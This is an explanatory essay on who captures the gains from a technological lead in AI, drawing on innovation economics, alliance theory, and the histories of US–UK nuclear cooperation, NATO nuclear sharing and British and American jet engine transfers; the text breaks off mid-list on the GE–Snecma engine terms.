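# Who captures an AI lead: a firm, a nation or an alliance

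## What it means to capture an AI lead

A developer has an AI lead when its systems can do something that rivals' systems cannot do, or will do only later. Analysts measure a lead by the months a follower needs to catch up or by the gap in scores on the same tests. Whoever receives a gain from the lead has captured that gain, whether or not they did the inventing. Economists have studied since the 1980s why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions, and political scientists have studied how governments turn a central position in the world economy into power over other governments. Both questions now arise for AI because the companies with the strongest models are American, but much of their equipment and many of their customers are abroad.

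Suppose a US company builds the best model in the world, runs it on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and sells it worldwide. Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that a single company supplies the machines for the most advanced chips. The US company has the customers, although it may be losing money on them. The chip factory and the machine maker get paid whichever developer wins. A Brazilian hospital that uses the model to read scans faster also gains, though it owns no part of the model or its supply chain. The US government collects some tax and may also be able to order the company to stop selling abroad. Calling anyone "ahead" in this case means little without specifying who gains and what they gain.

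### Four gains

A company's profit goes to its owners. Some of that profit is needed to keep the company in business. Economists call the rest rent, which the company earns because nobody else can supply the same thing. An AI lead is a source of rent until others catch up.

Wider income covers wages, taxes and consumer surplus. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, defines consumer surplus as the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price, so someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 has a surplus of $10. None of this income has to go to the developer's country. Wages go where the offices and data centres are. Taxes depend on who signs the contract. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that a British or European customer of a provider such as OpenAI deals with its Irish entity or its US parent, so the money leaves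 the customer's country as a charge that ordinary corporate tax does not cover. Consumer surplus goes to users in whatever country they live.

A state gains security from AI when the technology makes the state harder to attack or more likely to win if attacked. Much of this gain is relative, since a weapon that every army has gives none of them an edge. Security also has no market price, and a country can gain it without owning the technology if an ally that has it will use it on the country's behalf.

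Bargaining power is what a firm or a state can extract from others because they depend on the technology. It differs from rent, since a maker of luxury handbags may earn a large rent and have no power over anybody. A firm can also have bargaining power while earning little. An input far up the supply chain usually makes up a small share of the final product's cost, so a higher price for it barely matters, and Akimitsu concludes that the danger lies in losing the input altogether. A refiner of an obscure metal can therefore stop a whole industry even if it earns little.

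### Three units, and two ways out

One can count these gains for a firm, a nation or an alliance. An alliance here is a group of states with standing commitments to one another. They may commit to protect one another under a defence treaty, to provide goods or investment under a supply-chain pact, or to give each member shares and votes in a jointly owned body.

A firm's profit is also a gain for its nation to the extent that its shareholders live there or the state taxes it. But a firm can also act on its own. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal treats the leading developers as geopolitical actors that can cut a weaker state off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Segal also writes that middle powers, countries with economic or technical strength but no frontier developer, hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing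 it. Some also want a strong position in one part of the supply chain, such as chips or energy.

Some gains from an AI lead go to people outside the firm, the nation and the alliance. Users in any country, including rival states, keep the difference between what the AI is worth to them and what they pay for it. Imitators copy the idea and sell it or give it away.

### Why inventors lose out

The economist David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) gives the standard account of why innovating firms often earn so little from their inventions while customers, imitators, suppliers and other companies benefit. The revised text, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with EMI, a British records and electronics company whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield invented the CT scanner. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973 but could not provide the training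 and servicing that hospitals needed for so complicated a machine. General Electric and another US firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and could provide both. They took the scanner apart, copied its essential features and improved on it. By 1978 EMI had lost the market lead, and in 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover.

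Teece built a theory on two things that went wrong for EMI. First, EMI could not stop others from copying its invention. Teece calls the conditions that govern copying the appropriability regime, which is tight where patents, secrecy or sheer difficulty keep imitators out and loose where they do not. Second, EMI lacked the complementary assets an invention needs to make money, such as factories, sales channels or skilled staff. Some of these are generic, and an inventor can hire them from many suppliers (running shoes need no very special factory). Others are specialised to the invention, and few companies have them. When copying is easy and someone else owns the specialised assets, that owner can take most of the profit, or in the extreme case all of it. Factories matter little while designs are still changing, but once the market settles on one design, firms compete on price and those with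 cheap production gain the advantage.

Teece applied the argument to nations. RCA was chiefly responsible for colour television, but neither RCA nor its American licensees could manufacture competitively, and US manufacturers missed the largest part of the profits. He therefore warned that the United States could not live for long by designing products that Japan, Korea, Taiwan or Mexico manufactured. When production moved abroad, shareholders and top managers might do at least as well as before, but American workers would not. A foreign government can also take a share of the profit by closing its market, which forces the inventor to license local firms. It can claim part of the worldwide profit if its country is the cheapest place in the world to make the product, but no more than the profit on local sales if all it offers is its own customers.

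Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, put the same two concepts at the centre of their analysis of generative AI. EMI is an imperfect precedent for companies that sell AI over the internet, because it had to deliver its scanner to the customer, who could open it up, whereas closed AI developers keep the model on their own servers and charge for each use. A better precedent is Teece's own example of tight protection, a licensed petrochemical process. Such a process often needs a catalyst that the licensee cannot reproduce, so a licensee that breaks the contract can lose its supply and perhaps have to shut the plant. But keeping a model on a server does not prevent a rival from training a similar one. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, expected protection for AI to be weak. He classed AI as an enabling technology, one that many industries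 build on, and held that the pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value because so much of it spills over to others.

### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in his 2004 working paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that US innovators kept about 2 percent of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* discusses the paper.

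The idea behind the method is simple. Say an innovation cuts the cost of a product by $10. If the price stays where it was, the innovator keeps the $10. If competition pushes the price down by $9.30, the innovator keeps 70 cents and buyers get the rest. For a whole economy one can compare the growth of productivity with what happened to prices and profits. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept around 7 percent of the gain at first, and judged that imitation then wore away about 20 percent of that extra profit each year. In a simplified version of the calculation, where the cost saving lasts for ever,

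share kept = *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

where *a* is the share the innovator keeps at first, *d* is the yearly rate at which it erodes and *r* is the discount rate. With *a* = 0.07, *d* = 0.20 and a discount rate of 9 percent, the result is 0.022, or 2.2 percent. The formula also shows what a longer lead would be worth. Slow the erosion to 5 percent a year and the share rises only to 4.5 percent, because the innovator kept so little to begin with.

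*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimate to major industries and reached the same conclusion. The estimate is still an average, so a company with a strong patent or a monopoly can capture far more than 2 percent. Productivity growth also includes gains from public research and from many small improvements that nobody could have sold, which lowers the share. The 20 percent erosion rate was partly a judgement. A larger limitation for the question of nations is that the calculation assigns the other 98 percent to consumers without separating them by country.

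Surveys of AI users are consistent with Nordhaus's finding, though some of the estimates have wide margins of error. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked a sample of US adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. From the pattern of refusals, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. The median user would have accepted about $11, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. The answers were hypothetical, which may inflate the estimate, but capping valuations at $500 lowers it, since 12 percent of respondents refused even that sum. According to Nguyen, the estimate had reached $183 billion by July 2026, with more users and a slightly lower value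 per user than in March.

The developers' share of the gains is less clear. For 2024, Collis compared a US consumer surplus of $97 billion with about $7 billion of revenue and concluded that consumers had received about 93 percent of the gains. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a revenue figure of $14.2 billion, which is worldwide and includes sales to consumers but not to businesses. These figures don't support a precise split, but it seems fairly safe to say that American users get several times as much value from chatbots as they pay for them.

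### How states use chokepoints

A government may care less about the 2 percent than about the power to cut somebody off. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how private business creates that power by accident. Banks and internet companies prefer to connect where many others already have, so traffic gathers at a few hubs. These hubs are hard to replace because a competitor would have to persuade many users to move at once. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out, which the paper calls the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. More broadly, a chokepoint is any input with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's place in a network.

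To exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs physical or legal control over it, and domestic laws and agencies that allow it to use that control. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States could use SWIFT to collect information and to exclude a country, but only while its European allies agreed. On the internet, it could collect information without anyone's agreement, but it had no domestic institutions through which to demand another country's exclusion. When hubs lie in several countries, as in the AI supply chain, an alliance may therefore be the smallest unit that can use the chokepoint.

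Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who pioneered the study of interdependence, expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short and medium term, though they grant that networks may change in the longer run. They present their two cases as a test of plausibility, and two cases can't show much more than that. One of their historical examples somewhat supports Keohane and Nye, since Germany responded to Britain's dominance of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War by developing wireless.

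### Adding up the gains

The part of a lead's value that one can express in money is a sum:

total value = developer's profit + suppliers' rents + wages and taxes + users' surplus

Profit here means profit after tax, so that no dollar is counted twice, and wages count only to the extent that they exceed what the same people would have earned otherwise. Users include businesses. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, divides the gains among model providers, consumers, and the firms and workers that use the models or are displaced by them. Losses from displacement would be subtracted from the total, which excludes security and bargaining power.

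Suppose a developer in country A has the best model, which creates $100 billion of value a year. Allied countries make the chips and the machines.

| Billions of dollars a year (invented) | Country A | Its allies | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Suppliers' rents | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Wages and taxes | 14 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Users' surplus | 15 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
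| Total | 45 | 42 | 13 | 100 |

The allied rents are $6 billion for the chip factory and $4 billion for the machine maker, so the developer makes more profit than any other company. The alliance does best on wider income, with A's partners getting $32 billion in wages, taxes and surplus against $29 billion for A. Nation A has the bargaining power because it can hurt its allies sooner than they can hurt it. Its government can order the developer to cut them off tomorrow, but if they stop shipping chips in response, the chips already in A's data centres will keep working.

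If a rival in the rest of the world then copies the model and gives it away, the developer has to cut its price, and $9 billion of its profit becomes users' surplus, which spreads in the same proportions as before. A's total falls to about $39 billion and its allies' total rises to about $46 billion. The world as a whole is no poorer, but A is no longer the largest winner. It also loses most of its bargaining power, because an ally that loses access to the original can use the copy.

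### Five questions for any lead

Who gains from a technological lead depends largely on the answers to five questions, and those answers differ a good deal between nuclear weapons, jet engines, satellite navigation, semiconductors and AI.

- Can the owner refuse access? If anyone can use the technology without permission, nobody can charge for it or bargain with it, and nearly all the value goes to users.
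- Can the owner, or the owner's government, withdraw access later? A customer who reaches a model through the developer's servers has revocable access, which can end at will. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, stays with the user for good. Machinery falls somewhere in between: it works until it needs a spare part.
- Who holds the complementary assets? For AI these include chips, data centres, electricity and existing customers, and several of them lie outside the developer's control and some outside its country.
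- How fast can rivals copy? A lead of six months may be worth a great deal in a war and very little in a market, unless the leader can use those months to extend it.
- Whose law reaches the firm? The country of the headquarters has the obvious claim, but a factory, a foreign component or a large group of customers can give another government a hold as well. The usual instrument is an export control, a law under which a company needs a government licence before it supplies a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

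## Nuclear weapons: what allies received and what the United States kept

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and private firms had almost no claim on the gains. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946), a government commission owned all the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that explode in a bomb) and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. Companies ran the plants under contract. Congress also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for bombs or for making the material, and compensated the holders. Between 1943 and 1958, the American government adopted three different policies on how much to give its allies.

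### A partnership and its end

Britain's bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, began in 1941 and the American Manhattan Project in 1942, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). British findings helped persuade Washington that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort in 1941, when Britain was ahead, but the British responded coolly. By early 1943 the Americans were ahead and were sharing less with the British.

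Churchill won cooperation back at Quebec in August 1943, on terms that reflected the United States' larger share of the spending. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed the two governments never to use the bomb against each other. Neither could use it against anyone else, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. In return, Britain let the US president decide its share of any post-war industrial or commercial advantages. Scientists working in the same field would exchange everything they knew, but the governments would share information on building and running large plants only case by case.

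Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, describes how the two countries came to disagree over sharing plant know-how. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought Britain was entitled to help with its plutonium reactors because it had given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that he had meant basic science only, and that nobody had told him otherwise before he signed. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack.

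In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It prohibited any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a class of secrets called restricted data, which covered weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power. An American who passed such data to Britain to help it risked twenty years in prison. Senators had not seen the Quebec Agreement, which was secret. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if they had. There is reason to doubt this, since he said it six years after the Act passed, and members of Congress who learned of the British veto in 1947 wanted to get rid of it.

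Britain still had a share of the uranium ore the Americans needed. The two countries bought ore jointly, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and from July 1946 they split new supplies equally. Ore piled up in Britain, which could not yet use it, while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the British gave way and accepted a new arrangement, which ended the Quebec Agreement and its veto and gave the United States most of the ore from then on. In return Britain got nine areas of technical exchange, though Arneson concedes that the Americans were more restrictive about these than the British would have liked. In Teece's terms Britain held a complementary asset, and it seems to have given it up for little.

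### What Britain had to prove

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, but this did not restore the partnership as ministers had hoped it would. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which left Britain several years behind again. The U.S. Congress had loosened the law in 1951 to allow some exchange of information on reactors and materials, but not on weapon design. The British cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, and Britain tested one successfully in November 1957.

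On 2 July 1958 the U.S. Congress (1958) changed the law to let the president give another nation non-nuclear weapon parts, nuclear material for weapons and secret data on weapon design. The nation had to be contributing materially to mutual defence and to have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons of its own. The president also had to judge that the transfer carried no unreasonable risk. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained that "substantial progress" meant a country could make a variety of weapons, with its own laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff, and that theoretical knowledge and a few tests would not be enough.

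Only Britain qualified, and it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States the next day. The preamble states that both countries had made substantial progress (copy held by the International Panel on Fissile Materials). A 1959 amendment let Britain buy weapon parts other than warheads and allowed the two countries to transfer nuclear material to each other, the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo-American Agreement*). Britain later carried out 24 nuclear tests in Nevada. Other allies signed narrower agreements.

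So a country could get help making nuclear bombs once it had shown that it could make them alone. This made some sense, since giving secrets to an existing nuclear power does not create a new one. But British progress was only part of the reason for American help, and fear of the Soviet Union may have mattered as much. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in early October 1957, and later that month President Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. The successful British hydrogen bomb test came two weeks after that promise.

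### Polaris, a joint fleet and the French alternative

Britain also needed a way to deliver its warheads. It had planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers, but the United States cancelled the missile in 1962 because it no longer needed it for its own forces. Macmillan, left with an ageing bomber force, met President Kennedy at Nassau, and Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. Britain built the submarines and the warheads and assigned them to NATO except where its supreme national interests were at stake.

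Trident replaced Polaris in the 1990s on much the same basis. British submarines draw their Trident missiles from a pool that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission, so Britain's independence is secure in a crisis. It is much weaker over a decade or two, because an American government that wanted to disarm Britain could stop servicing the missiles and wait.

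American officials feared that West Germany would want what Britain had. They proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, which the participating allies would own jointly and man with mixed crews. The US Navy tried out a mixed crew on a destroyer, and it worked well enough. But the United States would keep a veto over firing, so allies would be paying for missiles they could not use alone, when they already had American protection. France was hostile, Britain was unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected to any German role. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan at the end of 1964.

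France had not yet tested a bomb in 1958, so it could not meet the American condition. It tested one in 1960, and after Nassau President de Gaulle turned down an offer of Polaris. France went on to build its own warheads, bombers, missiles and submarines. It left NATO's integrated command in the 1960s and has kept its nuclear planning separate even since its return in 2009, as *Strategic shift* (2026) recounts. The United States later helped France in secret, again aiding a country that had already shown it could manage without help. Richard Ullman reported in *The Covert French Connection* (1989) that from the early 1970s US officials guided French weapon designers, partly by telling them whether their approach was sound.

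| Arrangement | Who owns the warheads | Who provides the missiles or aircraft | Can the ally fire without US consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Trident | Britain | Britain, using US-made missiles that the US Navy services | Yes |
| French forces | France | France | Yes |
| Multilateral Force (never built) | Participating allies, jointly | Participating allies, jointly | No |
| NATO nuclear sharing | United States | The host country | No |

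### How NATO nuclear sharing works

Unlike Britain and France, most allies have no nuclear weapons of their own. Their main arrangement is nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry. NATO set out the main rules in a 2022 factsheet.

1. The United States owns the bombs, a type called the B61, and keeps custody of them in peacetime.
2. Host countries supply the aircraft and crews. The aircraft are "dual-capable", meaning that they fly ordinary missions too.
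3. The bombs have coded locks, and the United States holds the codes. An allied crew cannot arm a bomb until the US president releases it.
4. Before any mission, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group would have to approve, and the US president and the British prime minister would have to authorise it.

NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, giving allies consultation instead of the ownership promised under the Multilateral Force. At first only four countries had permanent seats, with three more rotating. Every ally has had a place since 1979 except France, which stays out by choice. The United States permanently chairs the senior body that advises the group. A host country can refuse to fly a mission but cannot order one, and its refusal would not stop the United States from using its own bombers or submarines. In its factsheet, NATO describes the arrangement as sharing a mission and the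 decisions about it, and states that it "is not the sharing of nuclear weapons."

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2026 that 100 to 120 of the bombs, roughly 3 percent of the American stockpile, were in Europe, at six or seven bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 100. Governments do not publish the figures, so these are all outside estimates. Turkey's position is unusual because a survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) lists it as a host but not among the countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe.

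The arrangement is growing. The United States finished deploying a new version of the bomb, the B61-12, in 2024. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft to join the sharing mission (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). They will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role from the early 2030s, its first since 1998. n-tv's *Rutte* (2026) raised the possibility that American bombs are already back in Britain, at Lakenheath, a US air base in eastern England, but this is uncertain.

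In June 2026 the Nuclear Planning Group agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning, according to Arab News' *NATO says it agrees to modernize nuclear capabilities* (2026). News emerged the same month that Washington was discussing additional host countries, although Höller's *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (2026) noted that no agreement was imminent. Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were in talks about a larger role, ABC News reported in *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026). By November Poland had applied to have its pilots trained for the nuclear mission, with no bombs stored on Polish soil, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026).

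### Who pays for protection

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains why the largest member of a military alliance pays more than its share. Deterrence is close to a public good. An arsenal that deters an attack on Belgium also deters one on Denmark at little extra cost, and it is hard to protect one ally while leaving out its neighbour. Each government buys defence until another dollar of spending would bring its own country less than a dollar of benefit, and ignores the benefit to its allies.

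A small example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that

value to a country of one more dollar of defence = its stake / total alliance spending

If a large country has a stake of $100 billion and a small one has a stake of $20 billion, each would spend up to its stake if it were alone. Once they are allied, another dollar of defence is worth each country's stake divided by their total spending. After the large country has spent $100 billion, another dollar is worth only 20 cents to the small country, which therefore spends nothing. The two together would do best at $120 billion, where the combined value of another dollar equals its cost. The large country therefore pays for all the defence, and the alliance has too little of it.

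In practice, small countries do spend something on defence, partly because armies serve national purposes as well as allied ones. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore tested a weaker prediction, that members with larger economies would spend a larger percentage of their income. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, Britain 7, West Germany 5.5, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. Across the 14 members with armed forces, the rank correlation between size of economy and share spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. By their figures, the United States had about 60 percent of the members' combined income and accounted for about 71 percent of their military spending.

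That is moderate support from a very small sample. Portugal is the main exception, since it was poor but spent 7.7 percent while fighting to keep its African colonies. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. But the American figure weakens the support, because it includes forces in Asia, which did little to protect allies like Denmark.

Later tests gave mixed results. Todd Sandler and John Forbes (1980) found that the link between an ally's size and its defence burden weakened after NATO began to rely more on conventional forces in the late 1960s. Tanks in Germany protect Germany more than they protect Portugal, so a government has more reason to pay for its own forces. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014) found the link returning from 2004. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) concluded that most smaller allies free-ride, but that their size does not determine how much.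 Fear of Russia now also matters a great deal. By NATO's estimates for 2025, Poland spent about 4.5 percent of its national income on defence and the United States about 3.2 percent.

### Who gained what

Allies received a large share of the security that American nuclear weapons provided. Dozens of governments have lived under this protection without paying for an arsenal, and the United States also gained because fewer countries built their own bombs.

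The United States kept control of the weapons and most of the bargaining power. In the mid-1970s it called its wider security relationship with South Korea into question, which made South Korea give up a French plant for extracting plutonium. A NATO country that hosts American nuclear weapons has access that the United States can revoke, much as a developer can revoke a customer's access to a closed AI model. Britain is better placed because it owns its warheads, and France is better placed still.

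Money mattered less, although some of it went to firms. To stay in the sharing arrangement, a country needs an aircraft certified for the B61-12. Germany ordered 35 F-35s for this purpose in 2022 and Britain will buy 12, all from the American firm Lockheed Martin. Income from civilian nuclear power was spread more widely. French and German reactor builders started with American licences and later became competitors.

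### Whether the promise would hold

Allies gained from the American nuclear guarantee only if the United States would actually fight a nuclear war for them. De Gaulle asked Kennedy in 1961 whether he would trade New York for Paris, and did not believe that he would. Once the Soviet Union could hit American cities, keeping the promise might have meant the destruction of the United States. Allied leaders raised the doubt again in 2025, when the German chancellor Friedrich Merz, the Polish prime minister Donald Tusk and others asked what would happen if they could not rely on American protection, as Sophia Besch and Jamie Kwong write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 12/11/2025* (2025).

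The usual reply is that a doubtful promise can still deter. Let *p* be the chance of retaliation, *G* what an attacker would gain if nothing happened and *L* what it would lose if the United States struck back. An attack is a bad bet whenever

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss would be twenty times the gain, a 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, made the same point when he said that 5 percent credibility would deter the Russians but it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. This argument holds for a full-scale invasion but is weaker for the seizure of a border town, because an attacker might reasonably put the chance of nuclear war over a single town at close to zero.

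Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser (2014) compared countries with and without nuclear-armed protectors and found that a formal defence pact with a nuclear power made attack less likely. Stationing the protector's weapons on the ally's territory added little protection. A host may therefore get most of its security from the treaty, while the weapons may mainly reassure its voters and give it a say in planning.

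European governments have started to seek a second nuclear protector in case the United States fails to defend them. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced more French warheads and a policy of "forward deterrence", which extends France's nuclear role in Europe. *Strategic shift* describes growing uptake of the policy among European states. The decision to fire still belongs to the French president alone.

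## Jet engines: a British invention, American production and a French partnership

Jet engines power airliners as well as bombers, so private firms had far more to gain from them than from nuclear weapons. Britain gave the technology to its ally the United States in 1941 and sold it to the Soviet Union, a future enemy, in 1947. In the 1970s the United States let a French company share the profits of an advanced American engine without letting it see the most valuable part.

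### Whittle's engine in America

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. Neither the Air Ministry nor private industry would back it, and he let the patent lapse, as King recounts in *A Decade of Jets* (1951). In 1936 he and a few investors founded Power Jets. The company ran its first engine in April 1937, and one of its engines first flew in May 1941.

On 1 October 1941 Britain flew an engine and several Power Jets staff to the United States and handed the engine to General Electric (GE). According to GE Aerospace, the company ran its own version in April 1942, about six months after the drawings arrived. Whittle spent ten weeks in America that summer helping, and in October a Bell fighter flew with GE's engines. GE could move so fast partly because it already had what Teece calls complementary assets. It made turbosuperchargers, which use a turbine in the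 exhaust to force more air into a piston engine.

The US government decided which American firms would benefit. It passed the British information only to GE, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers, all builders of steam turbines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982). When Whittle visited the aircraft maker Northrop in 1942, he at first refused to believe that its jet engineer, Vladimir Pavlecka, had seen none of the reports Britain had supplied.

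Britain got little in return. It hoped for American help in building jets for the war, but no American jet saw combat before Germany surrendered. British engine makers received new American alloys for turbine blades, which must withstand great heat.

Power Jets also did badly, mainly because of its own government. *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline of the company, shows that in April 1940 the ministry ordered production engines from two other firms, Rover and British Thomson-Houston, and decided to keep Power Jets for research only. Rolls-Royce later took over Rover's work. In 1943 Whittle proposed nationalising the whole jet engine industry, because his shareholders were the only private investors who had risked money on it. The minister, Stafford Cripps, nationalised only Power Jets. The government refused arbitration and paid about £135,000. None of this went to Whittle, though he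 later received an award of £100,000. He resigned in January 1946, and 16 key staff left with him. That April, the supply minister told Parliament that the state would do research and leave manufacture to established firms with large resources (Hansard, 1946).

GE soon moved to its own design, in which air flows straight through the engine. It built 35,000 of one such model, the J47 (Kellner, *The Story Of The 1st US Jet Engine*, 2021). Its rival Pratt & Whitney had dismissed jets in the 1930s and caught up by buying a licence for the Rolls-Royce Nene in 1947. Three years later another American firm, Wright, paid "several millions" for the rights to the British Sapphire engine. Time's *Wright's Rights* presented the deal as a sign that the United States was still far behind.

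Britain did not lose its lead by giving the engine away. King wrote in 1951 that Britain still led the world in designing jet airliners, and in 1952 the British Comet began the first commercial jet service. Two later developments did more damage. Three Comets broke up in flight in 1953 and 1954, and by the time engineers had dealt with the cause, metal fatigue, American manufacturers had caught up. The American industry also had far more money. It spent nearly $104 billion (in 1972 dollars) on research and development between 1945 and 1982, and the Defense Department paid about three-quarters of that.

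GE gained the most from the 1941 transfer, which also gave the United States a new industry. Rolls-Royce at least earned licence fees from the later deals, while Power Jets earned none from the 1941 transfer.

### The Nene and the MiG-15

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union ordered 20 Nene and Derwent engines, the best Rolls-Royce then had in production. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* describes the debate that followed in London. Britain was deep in debt and needed Soviet timber, which Moscow hinted it might withhold. Rolls-Royce was confident it could stay several steps ahead of any customer. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" He warned that the Soviets might be making copies in three to five years, but Attlee approved the sale.

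Sources disagree on how many jet engines Britain sold to the Soviet Union. The minister of supply, George Strauss, told Parliament that the Soviet Union had bought 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents in 1947, and that neither engine was still on the secret list (Hansard, 1951). FlightGlobal reported that a later minister gave the figures as 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents for 1946 to 1948. Strauss's figure is probably safer, since he was answering a question about exactly that. Britain sold no licence to make more. According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, a page on a Russian aviation site, the Soviet government had secretly decided to copy both engines by 15 February 1947, before the last of the purchased engines had arrived.

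The copying took about 18 months. According to the later minister, the Soviets had a prototype MiG-15 fighter with a Nene engine in July 1948 and had the aircraft in squadrons by October 1949. He estimated that Britain was five years ahead of the Soviet Union in 1946, and his ministry thought the sale had cut that lead by about two years. In Korea the MiG-15 outperformed every American fighter except the F-86. The head of the US Air Force, Hoyt Vandenberg, told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the Soviet copies were much better than the engine Britain had sold.

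Rolls-Royce was paid for about 55 engines, while American and British forces faced the aircraft that resulted. The loss therefore fell mainly on the alliance, which had no say in the sale. But not all Soviet progress came from the Nene. In 1954 Moscow unveiled bombers with its own engines, which appeared more powerful than the Comet's.

The sale also made the United States want control over British exports. When Britain planned to sell Comets with a newer engine, the Avon, American diplomats cited a 1949 agreement and argued that American help in developing the Avon gave Washington a say over who could buy it. One of them admitted privately that the American aircraft industry was pressing for restrictions. Churchill's cabinet unanimously refused to give the Americans a veto, and the Comet crashes ended the dispute before either side had to act.

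### General Electric, Snecma and the bomber engine

Most airliners use a type of jet engine called a turbofan. In the core at its centre, a compressor squeezes air, a combustor burns fuel in it and the hot gas spins a high-pressure turbine. The core is the hottest part of the engine and the hardest to make. A second turbine behind the core drives a large fan at the front, which provides most of the thrust.

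In April 1970 three executives from Snecma, an engine maker owned by the French state, met GE's managers in a Boston hotel bar and proposed a new airliner engine. Snecma had already tried Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney without much success, according to *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, a GE company history (Kennedy, 2019). GE had a suitable core in its F101, which it was developing with Air Force money for the B-1 bomber. GE wanted to keep access to the European market and to find a partner to share the cost, which officials later put at about $350 million.

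The Nixon administration refused the export licence in 1972 on grounds of national security. GE proposed a compromise early in 1973, and the French government indicated that President Georges Pompidou took a personal interest. Flanigan, Nixon's adviser on international economics, set out the choice for him in *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*. The State Department wanted to grant the licence, while the Defense Department preferred to keep pressing for an all-American engine. Flanigan thought the venture would make the French stronger competitors in the long run but might also stop the Europeans from forming an engine consortium without an American firm. Nixon met Pompidou in Iceland, and the White House issued Nixon's approval on 4 June 1973.

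The terms appear in Flanigan's memo and in Connor's *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (1976), a White House file on a later engine deal:

- GE would make the core in the United States and supply it as a "black box", without detailed design or manufacturing data.
- GE would take charge of fitting the whole engine together and would do the most sensitive testing at home.
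- France would protect whatever it learned about the core and would need American permission to pass it to a third country.
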